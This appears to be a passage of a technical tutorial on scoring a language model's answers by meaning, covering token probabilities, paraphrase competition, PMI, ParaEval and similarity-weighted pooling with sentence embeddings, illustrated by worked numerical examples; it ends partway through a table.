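# Scoring a language model's answers by meaning: pooling paraphrases with sentence embeddings

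## Output probabilities, wordings and sentence embeddings

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it implicitly assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the reply a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Researchers use these probabilities to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. Usually they look up the probability of one exact string, such as "computer". But the same model could have replied "PC" or "a personal computer", and the score for "computer" leaves out the probability of those replies. Scoring by meaning includes it, measuring how much probability the model gives to an answer in any wording.

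Scoring answers by meaning has several uses. A tester who grades a model against a reference answer may want to know how strongly the model favours that answer, as well as whether it printed it. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, uses a score of this kind alongside plain accuracy. An application that must choose between showing an answer and passing the user to a human needs an estimate of the model's confidence, the subject of *MARS* (2024). Hallucination detection, the search for fluent but false statements, relies on much the same quantity, because an answer is more likely to be invented when the model scatters its probability over many incompatible meanings. Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025), in *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, point out that a model can also concentrate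 its probability on one wrong meaning, and a detector that looks for uncertainty may then miss the error. Scoring by meaning can also help find leaks, because a model that has memorised a confidential passage may repeat it in other words, which a search for the exact passage would miss.

### From tokens to whole answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of a typical vocabulary at the order of 10,000 tokens. Most common words have a token of their own, while a rare word may take several. At each step the model reads the prompt and the tokens so far, and computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If x is the prompt and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, then

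p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A complete output ends with an end-of-reply token, whose probability is one of the factors in p(y|x). Without that factor, the probability of "computer" would include the probability of "computer monitor" and every other reply that begins with "computer". The values p(y|x) for all complete outputs y add up to 1 and form the model's output distribution.

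In an invented example, a prompt tells a short story and asks what Maya bought at the electronics shop. The model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "computer" as the first token and then 0.8 to the end marker, so the complete output "computer" has probability 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. For "a personal computer", the probabilities are 0.05 for "a", 0.1 for "personal", 0.8 for "computer" and 0.8 for the end marker, so the complete output has probability 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0032. The two answers mean the same thing in this context, but the first is nearly ninety times as probable.

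A wording's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a token never raises it and nearly always lowers it. Longer wordings therefore tend to get lower probabilities. *LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in recommender systems that rank items by the probability of their titles. These systems add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are never positive, so a long title accumulates more negative terms and tends to rank below a short one. The way a program splits words into tokens can also affect which wording gets the higher probability. The program used in *Under the Influence* (2026), for example, splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one.

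A common correction is to take the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This length-normalised score, which *LUMOS* uses, amounts to an average probability per token. In the shop example it brings "computer" to 0.53 and "a personal computer" to 0.24, a much smaller relative gap. However, the result is no longer a probability, as *MARS* acknowledges, so the scores of different answers can add up to more than 1. If "PC" has probability 0.22 and "printer" 0.32, each of them one token plus the end marker, the normalised scores of "computer", "PC" and "printer" add up to more than 1.5. Normalising can also overcorrect, and Li and colleagues found that it biased recommendations towards long titles. Their system may only produce titles from a fixed catalogue, and a long title contains many tokens that are almost certain once the first few have narrowed the choice.

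### One answer in several wordings

Length is only part of the problem, because short paraphrases also split probability between them. In the shop example, the model gives 0.28 to "computer", 0.22 to "PC", 0.32 to "printer" and 0.18 to everything else. It therefore puts 0.50 on Maya having bought a computer, but because that total is split between two common words, "printer", which has no common synonym, scores highest as a single string. Length normalisation doesn't fix this, since all three replies are equally long.

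Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*, with "computer" and "PC" as their example. A surface form is one exact string, or wording. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the model assigns to one wording of an answer it can't assign to another, and comparing single strings favours answers that have few paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the right option may be a rare wording of an answer the model would have worded differently.

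Baldonado and colleagues argue that the remedy, in principle, is to assign probability to concepts rather than strings, by grouping strings that mean the same thing and adding up the probabilities within each group. They tried this on a task where "means the same" has an exact definition. A language model translated descriptions of small programs into formal conditions, and an automatic solver helped determine which conditions were logically equivalent.

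Ordinary English has no such solver, and its equivalences are less exact. In the shop example, "A laptop" probably accounts for some of the remaining 0.18. A laptop is a computer, but the reply adds a detail that "computer" leaves open, and whether it should count in full depends on why one is asking. The pooled score allows for this by adding up the probabilities of all outputs, each weighted by how close its meaning is to the answer's. Computing it requires some access to the outputs and a measure of closeness.

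### Sampling and the sampling temperature

A language model has too many possible outputs to list. With 10,000 possible tokens at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten tokens. Baptista and colleagues estimate that a text of several paragraphs has roughly a hundred tokens, and there are 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of that length. Nearly all of these are gibberish with almost no probability, but there are still far too many sensible ones to go through.

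A program can sample outputs from the model. It draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats this for each next token until it draws the end marker. Each run produces one complete output, and the probability that this output is y is p(y|x). In a thousand runs of the shop question, about 280 outputs would be "computer" and about 220 would be "PC".

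Many programs let the user make the draws more or less varied through a setting called the sampling temperature, T. The model first produces a raw score zᵢ for each token i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) spells out. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) puts the same operation in a form that is easier to work by hand: raise each next-token probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 these become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. At T = 0, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, the draw stops being random and the program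 always takes the top-scoring token.

A single reply at T = 0 gives little information about the whole distribution. If "printer" has probability 0.33 as a first token and "computer" has 0.35, the program prints "computer" every time, although "printer" is the more likely complete output. The temperature acts at every token, so samples at any setting other than T = 1 come from a distribution that differs from p(y|x), and the differences can build up over a long reply. Other settings also change the distribution. Baldonado and colleagues ran their model at its defaults, a temperature of 0.7 and two cut-offs that discard unlikely tokens, and they note that this made the distribution more lopsided than the model's own and removed its tail.

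Users of some recent commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. Google deprecated the temperature setting in its Gemini programming interface on July 21, 2026, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports the same of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Users who sample from these models can measure only the distribution that the provider serves, because they can't set T to 1 to recover the underlying distribution.

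### Sentence embeddings

A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, but Baptista and colleagues explain why these vectors can't be relied on to measure closeness of meaning. Training doesn't ensure that two synonyms get nearby vectors, and if one synonym is a single token while the other takes three, the longer one has no single vector to compare.

A sentence encoder is a network that turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, called the text's sentence embedding. Texts of similar meaning should get vectors that point in similar directions. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that most encoders share, in which a pretrained language model produces one vector per word and a pooling step merges these into a single vector. A current example is Google's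 EmbeddingGemma 2, described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026). It passes the text through 24 layers, in which each token's vector takes in information from all the others. It then averages the token vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers, and rescales the result to length 1.

Averaging a language model's output vectors isn't enough to produce good sentence embeddings. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the output vectors of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. The mean rank correlation over seven datasets was 0.55, lower than the 0.61 they got by averaging an older kind of single-word vector. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, a network of the same size reached 0.75.

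That further training works by comparison. One version from Reimers and Gurevych takes three sentences at a time: an anchor a, a sentence p that belongs near it, and a sentence n that doesn't. Using the same letters for the embeddings, training minimises the penalty

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0),

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between a and p. If p lies at distance 0.6 from the anchor and n at distance 1.1, the penalty is 0.5, and training shifts the network's parameters so that p moves closer or n moves away. The penalty reaches zero once n is farther off than p by at least 1. Newer encoders mostly use a broader form of the same idea, contrastive learning, which compares each matching pair with many non-matching texts at once.

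The sentences an encoder places close together depend on the pairs it was trained on. Some training sets consist of paraphrases, but many do not. The popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on more than a billion pairs, according to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025), which gives questions and their answers on the site Stack Exchange as an example. A question and its answer are related but don't mean the same thing, so an encoder trained on such pairs picks up shared topic as well as shared meaning. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a stricter method, which pulls together different phrasings of the same claim about a document and pushes apart claims that are true to the document and claims that are not.

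The encoder handles each text separately, so comparing texts takes little compute. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that a network that has to read every pair together would take about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because there are almost 50 million pairs. With one embedding per sentence, the search took about five seconds.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

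cos(a, y) = (a · y) / (‖a‖ ‖y‖).

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. For a = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If y is instead (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Doubling the original y to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. For encoders that rescale every embedding to length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the numerator.

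The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but unrelated sentences tend to score near 0. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used Sentence Transformers library, gives examples from a small encoder. "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 against "The new movie is so great", 0.05 against a sentence about a dog in a garden, and −0.05 against one about a woman watching television. The library also finds paraphrases in large collections by comparing all the sentences and returning the pairs with the highest cosines, as its *Paraphrase Mining* page describes.

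Intermediate cosine similarities need interpreting, because whether two sentences give the same answer depends on the question, and the cosine doesn't take the question into account. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine similarity of 0.67. They give the same answer to someone who asked whether to take an umbrella, but not to someone who asked about cloud cover.

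## Checking whether wording distorts a score

Pooling requires choosing an encoder, drawing samples and deciding how similar an output must be to count. It is worth doing only where the wording of the answers changes a result, such as which option a model appears to choose or which of two models scores higher. Wording changes the result in the shop example, where "printer" ranks first only when each string is scored separately. In other cases, one wording has nearly all the probability of its meaning, and pooling would change almost nothing. A tester can sometimes use the probabilities of the listed answers alone to rule out that wording has distorted the model's apparent choice.

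### Correcting for rare wordings

Holtzman and colleagues showed that surface form competition can reverse a model's choice. Asked for the most populous country in North America, the language model GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the first option is written as "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability the model gives the same string without the question:

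p(y|x) / p(y|x₀),

where x₀ is a short neutral prompt such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between question and answer. It measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. A rare wording has a small numerator but also a small denominator, so the division offsets its handicap.

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. PMI had the best accuracy, or tied for best, on 62% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

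PMI doesn't add up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings, so it can leave the problem unsolved. Suppose a neutral prompt gives "computer" and "printer" a probability of 0.02 each. The ratios in the shop example are then 0.28/0.02 = 14 and 0.32/0.02 = 16, and "printer" still wins. If the neutral probability of "computer" were 0.01, its ratio would be 28 and it would win. PMI ignores the 0.22 probability of "PC" in both cases. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that nobody knows when PMI picks the same option as adding up all the wordings would. PMI also lowers the scores of answers that fit many different questions.

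To test whether competition between wordings caused the low scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a dataset of causes and effects. Normally the model scores two possible causes as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores the same continuation, that the bar closed, after each cause, so no wordings compete. Raw probability, length normalisation and PMI then necessarily gave identical accuracies, because a fixed string has the same length and the same neutral probability every time. Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless took the agreement as support for their explanation. It is more informative to compare raw accuracy before and after the reversal. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

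It is also unclear whether one of their examples counts as distortion. GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30 AM" roughly a fiftieth of the probability of "it was 3 AM", which they considered undesirable because both answers are correct and similar in meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, rejects the assumption that paraphrases should get similar probabilities, because paraphrases usually carry different amounts of information. People do say "3 AM" more often than "3:30 AM", and a good language model should reflect that. The error occurs when a tester treats the probability of one wording as the probability of the meaning.

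### When unlisted wordings can change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned competition into a quantity. For each listed option ℓ, let G(ℓ) be the set of all wordings that mean the same, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is the probability that falls on the unlisted synonyms:

C = Σ [p(G(ℓ)|x) − p(ℓ|x)], summed over the listed options.

With "computer" and "printer" as the options and "PC" as the only synonym, C = (0.50 − 0.28) + (0.32 − 0.32) = 0.22.

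Nobody can list every synonym, so Wiegreffe and colleagues put an upper bound on C instead. Let m be the total probability of the listed options. The missing synonyms' probability is part of the remaining 1 − m, so C can't exceed 1 − m. In the shop example, m is 0.60, so C is at most 0.40.

This leads to a simple test. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two most probable options, unlisted wordings can't change the choice when

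1 − m < p(ℓ₁|x) − p(ℓ₂|x).

The runner-up then stays behind even if all the unlisted probability belongs to it. Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 unlisted. If all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. In the shop example, the unlisted probability is 0.40 and the gap is only 0.04, so the condition fails. This doesn't prove that wording has distorted the choice. If the whole 0.40 were on "camera", "printer" would be the right choice by meaning too.

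These definitions also imply that the probability of an option's meaning lies between p(ℓ|x) and p(ℓ|x) + 1 − m. That range is 0.55 to 0.65 for the whirlpool bath and 0.28 to 0.68 for the computer. If a tester needs the model's confidence as well as its choice, the unlisted probability itself should therefore be small.

The calculation assumes that the listed probabilities don't overlap, which is true if each includes the end marker. Without the end marker, two probabilities overlap when one option is the beginning of another. Wiegreffe and colleagues found such options in at most 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

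How often the condition holds depends heavily on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried three formats: the question alone, the question with the possible answers written out, and the question with lettered answers, which the model answers with just a letter. The table gives their MMLU results for two older models, with one worked example in the prompt. OPT 30B was trained only to predict the next token, while text-davinci-003 had further training. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

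| Model | Prompt format | Average probability on listed options | Questions that meet the condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Question alone | 5% | 4% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | Answers written out | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | Lettered answers | 99.9% | 100% | 65% |
| OPT 30B | Question alone | 3% | 1% | 34% |
| OPT 30B | Answers written out | 71% | 38% | 31% |
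| OPT 30B | Lettered answers | 98% | 78% | 27% |

For OPT 30B, accuracy fell as the probability on the options rose. The drop was larger for the GPT-3 model curie on a set of commonsense questions, where accuracy fell from 52% with the question alone to 20% with lettered answers, no better than guessing. Showing the options makes the model put its probability on the permitted strings, but doesn't necessarily help it pick the right one. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the bare question suits such models because it is closest to the text prediction they were trained for. Changing the prompt also changes the output distribution, so a lettered test can't measure how a model spreads its probability when it answers freely.

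The effect of PMI also depends on the prompt. It generally helped when the prompt left out the options, but with lettered answers it cut the accuracy of text-davinci-003 on MMLU from 65% to 53%. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring rules partly by how clearly they separate a model from random guessing. On that criterion, PMI won 66% of its comparisons with other rules for models of two billion parameters, but only 17% for models of seven to nine billion. They tested only three of the larger models and call the difference suggestive. They also found that two evaluation setups that differed in five choices, including length normalisation, ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

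### Unlisted probability without paraphrases

The listed options can have a low total probability for reasons other than synonyms. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question instead. Over 120 prompts, the median probability that its reply began with a permitted number was about 10⁻¹⁵.

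Many programs rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1, which here would turn five tiny probabilities into an ordinary-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues scored these forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than one where the reader was wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. Pooling paraphrases would not have helped, because the remaining probability was on answers to a different question.

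Guo and colleagues recommend checking the options' total probability before rescaling, and they treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. They sum only the options' first-token probabilities, which can overstate the probability of the full options. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps the probability outside the listed meanings as a separate quantity, called unexpressed mass, which can be large for open questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that a small model gave the listed answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud* almost no total probability before he trained it on the task.

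### ParaEval: rewording the answers

Where the condition fails, a tester can reword the options and see whether the result changes. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues developed ParaEval at Meta to do this (*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026). They tested it on models that should have scored about the same. At each of three sizes (one, three and eight billion parameters), one model was trained on English educational web text and another on a machine translation of that text into Spanish. Each language had its own tokenizer, and both averaged about five characters per token, so neither language had an advantage in length. Each model answered the same questions in the language it was trained on.

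On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model chose the right option 71.6% of the time and the Spanish one 66.3%, a gap of 5.3 points. Dividing the log-likelihoods by the number of characters widened the gap to 5.9 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. PMI narrowed it only to 4.4. But when the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing between options, the English model got 33.1% right and the Spanish one 33.2%, putting the Spanish model ahead by 0.1 points.

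The written test also used prompts in the model's own language with five worked examples, while the other tests used an English prompt template without examples. In the multiple-choice test, switching the Spanish model to a Spanish template cut the raw gap from 5.3 to 4.0 points, and adding five examples cut it further to 1.8. Most of the original gap therefore came from the prompt. Janeiro and colleagues used the improved prompts for their main experiments, where the average gap over three training runs was 2.3 points.

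To measure the effect of answer wording, Janeiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write five paraphrases of each option. When they scored only the correct answer by its most probable version, the English models' accuracy rose by about 8 points at the smallest size and about 14 at the two larger ones. When they scored only the wrong answers this way, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points. They conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

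The one-sided tests don't fully support that conclusion. The best of six wordings can't score lower than the original, so paraphrasing only one side gives that side an advantage, whether or not the model knows the answer. In their MMLU results, the smallest English model scored 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Rewording only the correct answers raised its score to 62.5%, while rewording all the options raised it to only 34%.

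ParaEval rewords all the options and scores each by its most probable version. This reduced the ARC-Easy gap from 2.3 points to 0.3, and the MMLU gaps at the three sizes from 2.7, 3.8 and 3.4 to about half a point each. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one question, the correct "parasite-host" had probability 0.015, below "mutualism" at 0.027, but its paraphrase "parasitism" had 0.61. In another, the model's original success depended on the phrasing, because it gave the correct "They slow down" a higher probability than "They speed up" but gave "Their speed decreases" a slightly lower one than "Their speed increases".

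A comparison within English supports the explanation. Janeiro and colleagues trained another small model on text they had translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the standard English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points below it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. With ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the retranslated model scored 1.3 points higher than the standard one on HellaSwag.

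Some gaps survived the correction:

- With scores divided by the number of characters, the English model still led by 2.5 points on ARC-Easy.
- When Gemini wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude, the HellaSwag gap stayed at 0.8 points for the smallest models and only fell from 1.6 to 1.5 for the largest.
- Among large public models, the MMLU gap of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 7.3 to 4.1 points, and the gap of GPT-OSS 120B on the harder ARC-Challenge questions fell from 12.2 to 9.9. Nobody matched the English and Spanish training text of these models, so part of the difference may be real.
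- On TriviaQA, where models write their answers, a longer list of accepted answers left gaps of 2.2 to 6.6 points. All of them fell below 2 when language models judged the answers.

### Best paraphrase, average or sum

Janeiro and colleagues take the maximum over paraphrases to test a model's knowledge of a fact in any form. They argue that an average or a sum would measure whether the model gives high probability to every form. This is true of an average of log-likelihoods, which one odd paraphrase can lower sharply, but not of a sum of probabilities. For example, if "computer" has probability 0.28 and "PC" has 0.22, averaging their log-likelihoods is equivalent to a probability of about 0.25. Adding a stilted wording with probability 0.0001 lowers that to 0.018, but leaves the maximum at 0.28 and raises the sum from 0.50 to 0.5001.

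The table shows the English model's lead over the Spanish one, in percentage points, under each of the three rules. The sum is taken over probabilities and is reported as a logarithm.

| Test and model size | Original wording | Maximum | Average log-likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1 billion | 2.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3 billion | 1.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8 billion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
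| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag, 3 billion | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag, 8 billion | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The average does badly on the ARC questions, while the maximum and the sum are close. The maximum has the smaller gap between languages on ARC, but at the smallest size its difference from the sum is less than the variation between training runs, and the larger sizes had only one run each. Reducing the gap between languages is also a different goal from measuring how much probability a meaning has.

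The two rules can choose different answers. In the shop example, the maximum picks "printer" by 0.32 to 0.28, while the sum picks the computer by 0.50 to 0.32. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the same effect on a small scale. Its scoring program adds up the versions of each option with and without a leading space, so an option with two versions at 0.25 each beats one with a single version at 0.40.

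The maximum is useful for testing whether at least one wording of the right answer beats every wording of the wrong ones. Only the sum gives the probability that the model will express a given meaning, provided the wordings are distinct complete outputs. Dividing the sum by the number of wordings, as *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) does, keeps an option from winning merely because its list is longer. But it also brings back the penalty for having synonyms. The computer's 0.50 becomes 0.25, and "printer" wins again. The reason for the pooled score is that a sum over a list still misses any wording that nobody thought to include.

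### A diagnostic procedure

These checks can be combined into a short procedure, which a tester can run on a sample of questions before deciding whether to pool.

1. **Measure the unlisted probability.** Compute the probability of each listed answer as a complete output, with the end marker and without length normalisation, using the prompt from the actual test. Add these up and subtract the total from 1. The shop example gives 0.40.
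2. **Compare it with the gap between the top two answers.** If it is smaller, unlisted wordings can't change the choice, and a tester who needs only the choice can stop. In the shop example 0.40 is far larger than the gap of 0.04, so the check continues.
3. **Look at what the model says instead.** Draw perhaps a hundred outputs at T = 1 and read the ones that match no listed answer. If they answer a different question or ignore the required format, fix the prompt and start again. If many are paraphrases such as "PC", go on.
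4. **Reword and rescore.** Write the same number of paraphrases for every option, right or wrong, and discard any that could fit two options. Rescore with both the maximum and the sum, and count how many choices change and whether any models swap places. If the results hold under both rules, one wording per answer is probably enough for that test. If the sum changes them, as it does in the shop example, the model is splitting its probability between wordings and pooling is worth the effort.

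## Computing the pooled score

The simplest method, hard pooling, puts each of a model's outputs in exactly one group of outputs with the same meaning, then adds up the probabilities in each group. In the shop example, this gave "computer" and "PC" a combined probability of 0.50. The pooled score is a soft version, in which an output can count partly towards an answer.

### Hard pooling

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning as the total probability of the outputs that express it:

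p(c|x) = Σ p(y|x), summed over the outputs y in c.

Here c is a semantic cluster, a group of outputs with the same meaning. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The first two answers form one cluster, with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Each output belongs to exactly one cluster, so the cluster probabilities add up to 1. A cluster's probability is the chance that the model's next reply will have that meaning.

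Kuhn and colleagues form the clusters with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Two outputs belong to the same cluster if each follows from the other. The classifier's input includes the question as well as the answers, since "Paris." doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris." without the question. They checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled outputs, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

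Other methods judge equivalence differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters answers by their sentence embeddings. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks language models whether two answers are the same, and groups them if "yes" gets at least half of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

### Near-equivalent answers

Hard pooling works well for "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing, but less well for answers that mean only nearly the same thing. Suppose a prompt describes a six-year-old with a recurring fever and asks which doctor the parents should see. The table gives the model's possible outputs and their cosine similarities to two of them. All the numbers are assumed.

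| Output | Probability | Cosine to "pediatrician" | Cosine to "family doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pediatrician | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| paediatrician | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| children's doctor | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| family doctor | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1 |
| surgeon | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Most readers would group the first three answers, giving a children's specialist a total probability of 0.60. As single strings, however, "family doctor" is more probable than "pediatrician" (0.35 versus 0.30).

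If a program treats two outputs as equivalent when their cosine is at least 0.78, then "children's doctor" is equivalent to both "pediatrician" and "family doctor", but those two aren't equivalent to each other. True sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Judgements made with a threshold or a classifier may not be transitive. When they aren't, no set of clusters can agree with all of them, and the result depends on how the program resolves the conflict.

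One common procedure, which Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, takes the outputs one at a time. It adds each to a cluster that already contains an equivalent output, or starts a new cluster if there is none. Suppose the program goes through the outputs from most to least probable and picks the first cluster that fits. "Children's doctor" then joins "family doctor", and the scores are 0.47 for the family doctor and 0.48 for the pediatrician. If "pediatrician" comes before "family doctor", "children's doctor" joins "pediatrician" instead, and the scores are 0.35 for the family doctor and 0.60 for the pediatrician.

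*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* compares each new answer with the most probable member of every cluster and picks the best match, which here would also give 0.60 and 0.35. This takes far fewer comparisons than checking all pairs, but the paper acknowledges that it assumes equivalence is transitive within a meaning. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting invented answers to questions about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of equivalences. Here, "children's doctor" links the pediatrician and family doctor answers, so they end up in one cluster with at least 0.95 of the probability.

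Averaging makes such chains less likely. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) merges clusters according to the average dissimilarity between their members. If the cosine between "paediatrician" and "children's doctor" is about 0.87, those two and "pediatrician" merge first. "Family doctor" has an average cosine of 0.73 with those three, so it stays out. But a threshold of 0.72 would let it in and add its whole 0.35 to the cluster's score.

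Even without such conflicts, a yes-or-no judgement discards information. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, object that it ignores how far apart two answers are, so a near miss and a contradiction both count as different. Requiring each answer to imply the other also separates answers that differ only in detail. "A laptop" implies "a computer", but not the reverse, so "a laptop" adds nothing to the total for "a computer". Graded weights avoid this. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that a method with graded weights can distinguish related outputs from equivalent ones, which hard clustering can't.

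### The formula

The pooled score of an answer a is

S(a) = Σ p(y|x) · k(a,y), summed over all complete outputs y,

with the similarity weight

k(a,y) = exp((cos(a,y) − 1)/τ).

An output whose embedding points the same way as the answer's has a cosine of 1 and a weight of exp(0) = 1, so it counts in full. Each time the cosine drops by τ, the similarity temperature, the weight is multiplied by 1/e, or about 0.37. At τ = 0.05, an output with a cosine of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.37, and one with a cosine of 0.90 has a weight of about 0.14.

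"Children's doctor" can count a lot towards "pediatrician" and a little towards "family doctor". The program doesn't have to group the outputs, so the problem of transitivity doesn't arise.

If one draws outputs from the model at random and averages their similarity weights with a, the average approaches S(a) as the number of draws grows. Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, calls this quantity typicality and allows any symmetric weight between 0 and 1 that gives each item a weight of 1 with itself. Miller shows that if the weight is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, an item's typicality equals the probability of its group, so hard pooling is a special case of the same sum.

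Each output contributes its probability times its weight. In the medical question, with τ = 0.05, the weight of "paediatrician" towards "pediatrician" is exp((0.97 − 1)/0.05) = exp(−0.6) = 0.55, so its contribution is 0.18 × 0.55 = 0.099.

| Output | Contribution to "pediatrician" | Contribution to "family doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| pediatrician | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| paediatrician | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| children's doctor | 0.011 | 0.002 |
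| family doctor | 0.001 | 0.350 |
| surgeon | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Pooled score** | **0.411** | **0.353** |

Pooling has reversed the order, and "pediatrician" now leads by 0.41 to 0.35. Its score is still well below 0.60, the total probability of the three wordings, because at this temperature the British spelling contributes only 55% of its probability and "children's doctor" only 9%. The pooled score therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that the model will recommend a pediatrician.

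At a higher temperature, paraphrases count more fully toward the score, but outputs with a different meaning also count more. The next table shows leakage, the share of each score that comes from these outputs.

| τ | "pediatrician" | of which leakage | "family doctor" | of which leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
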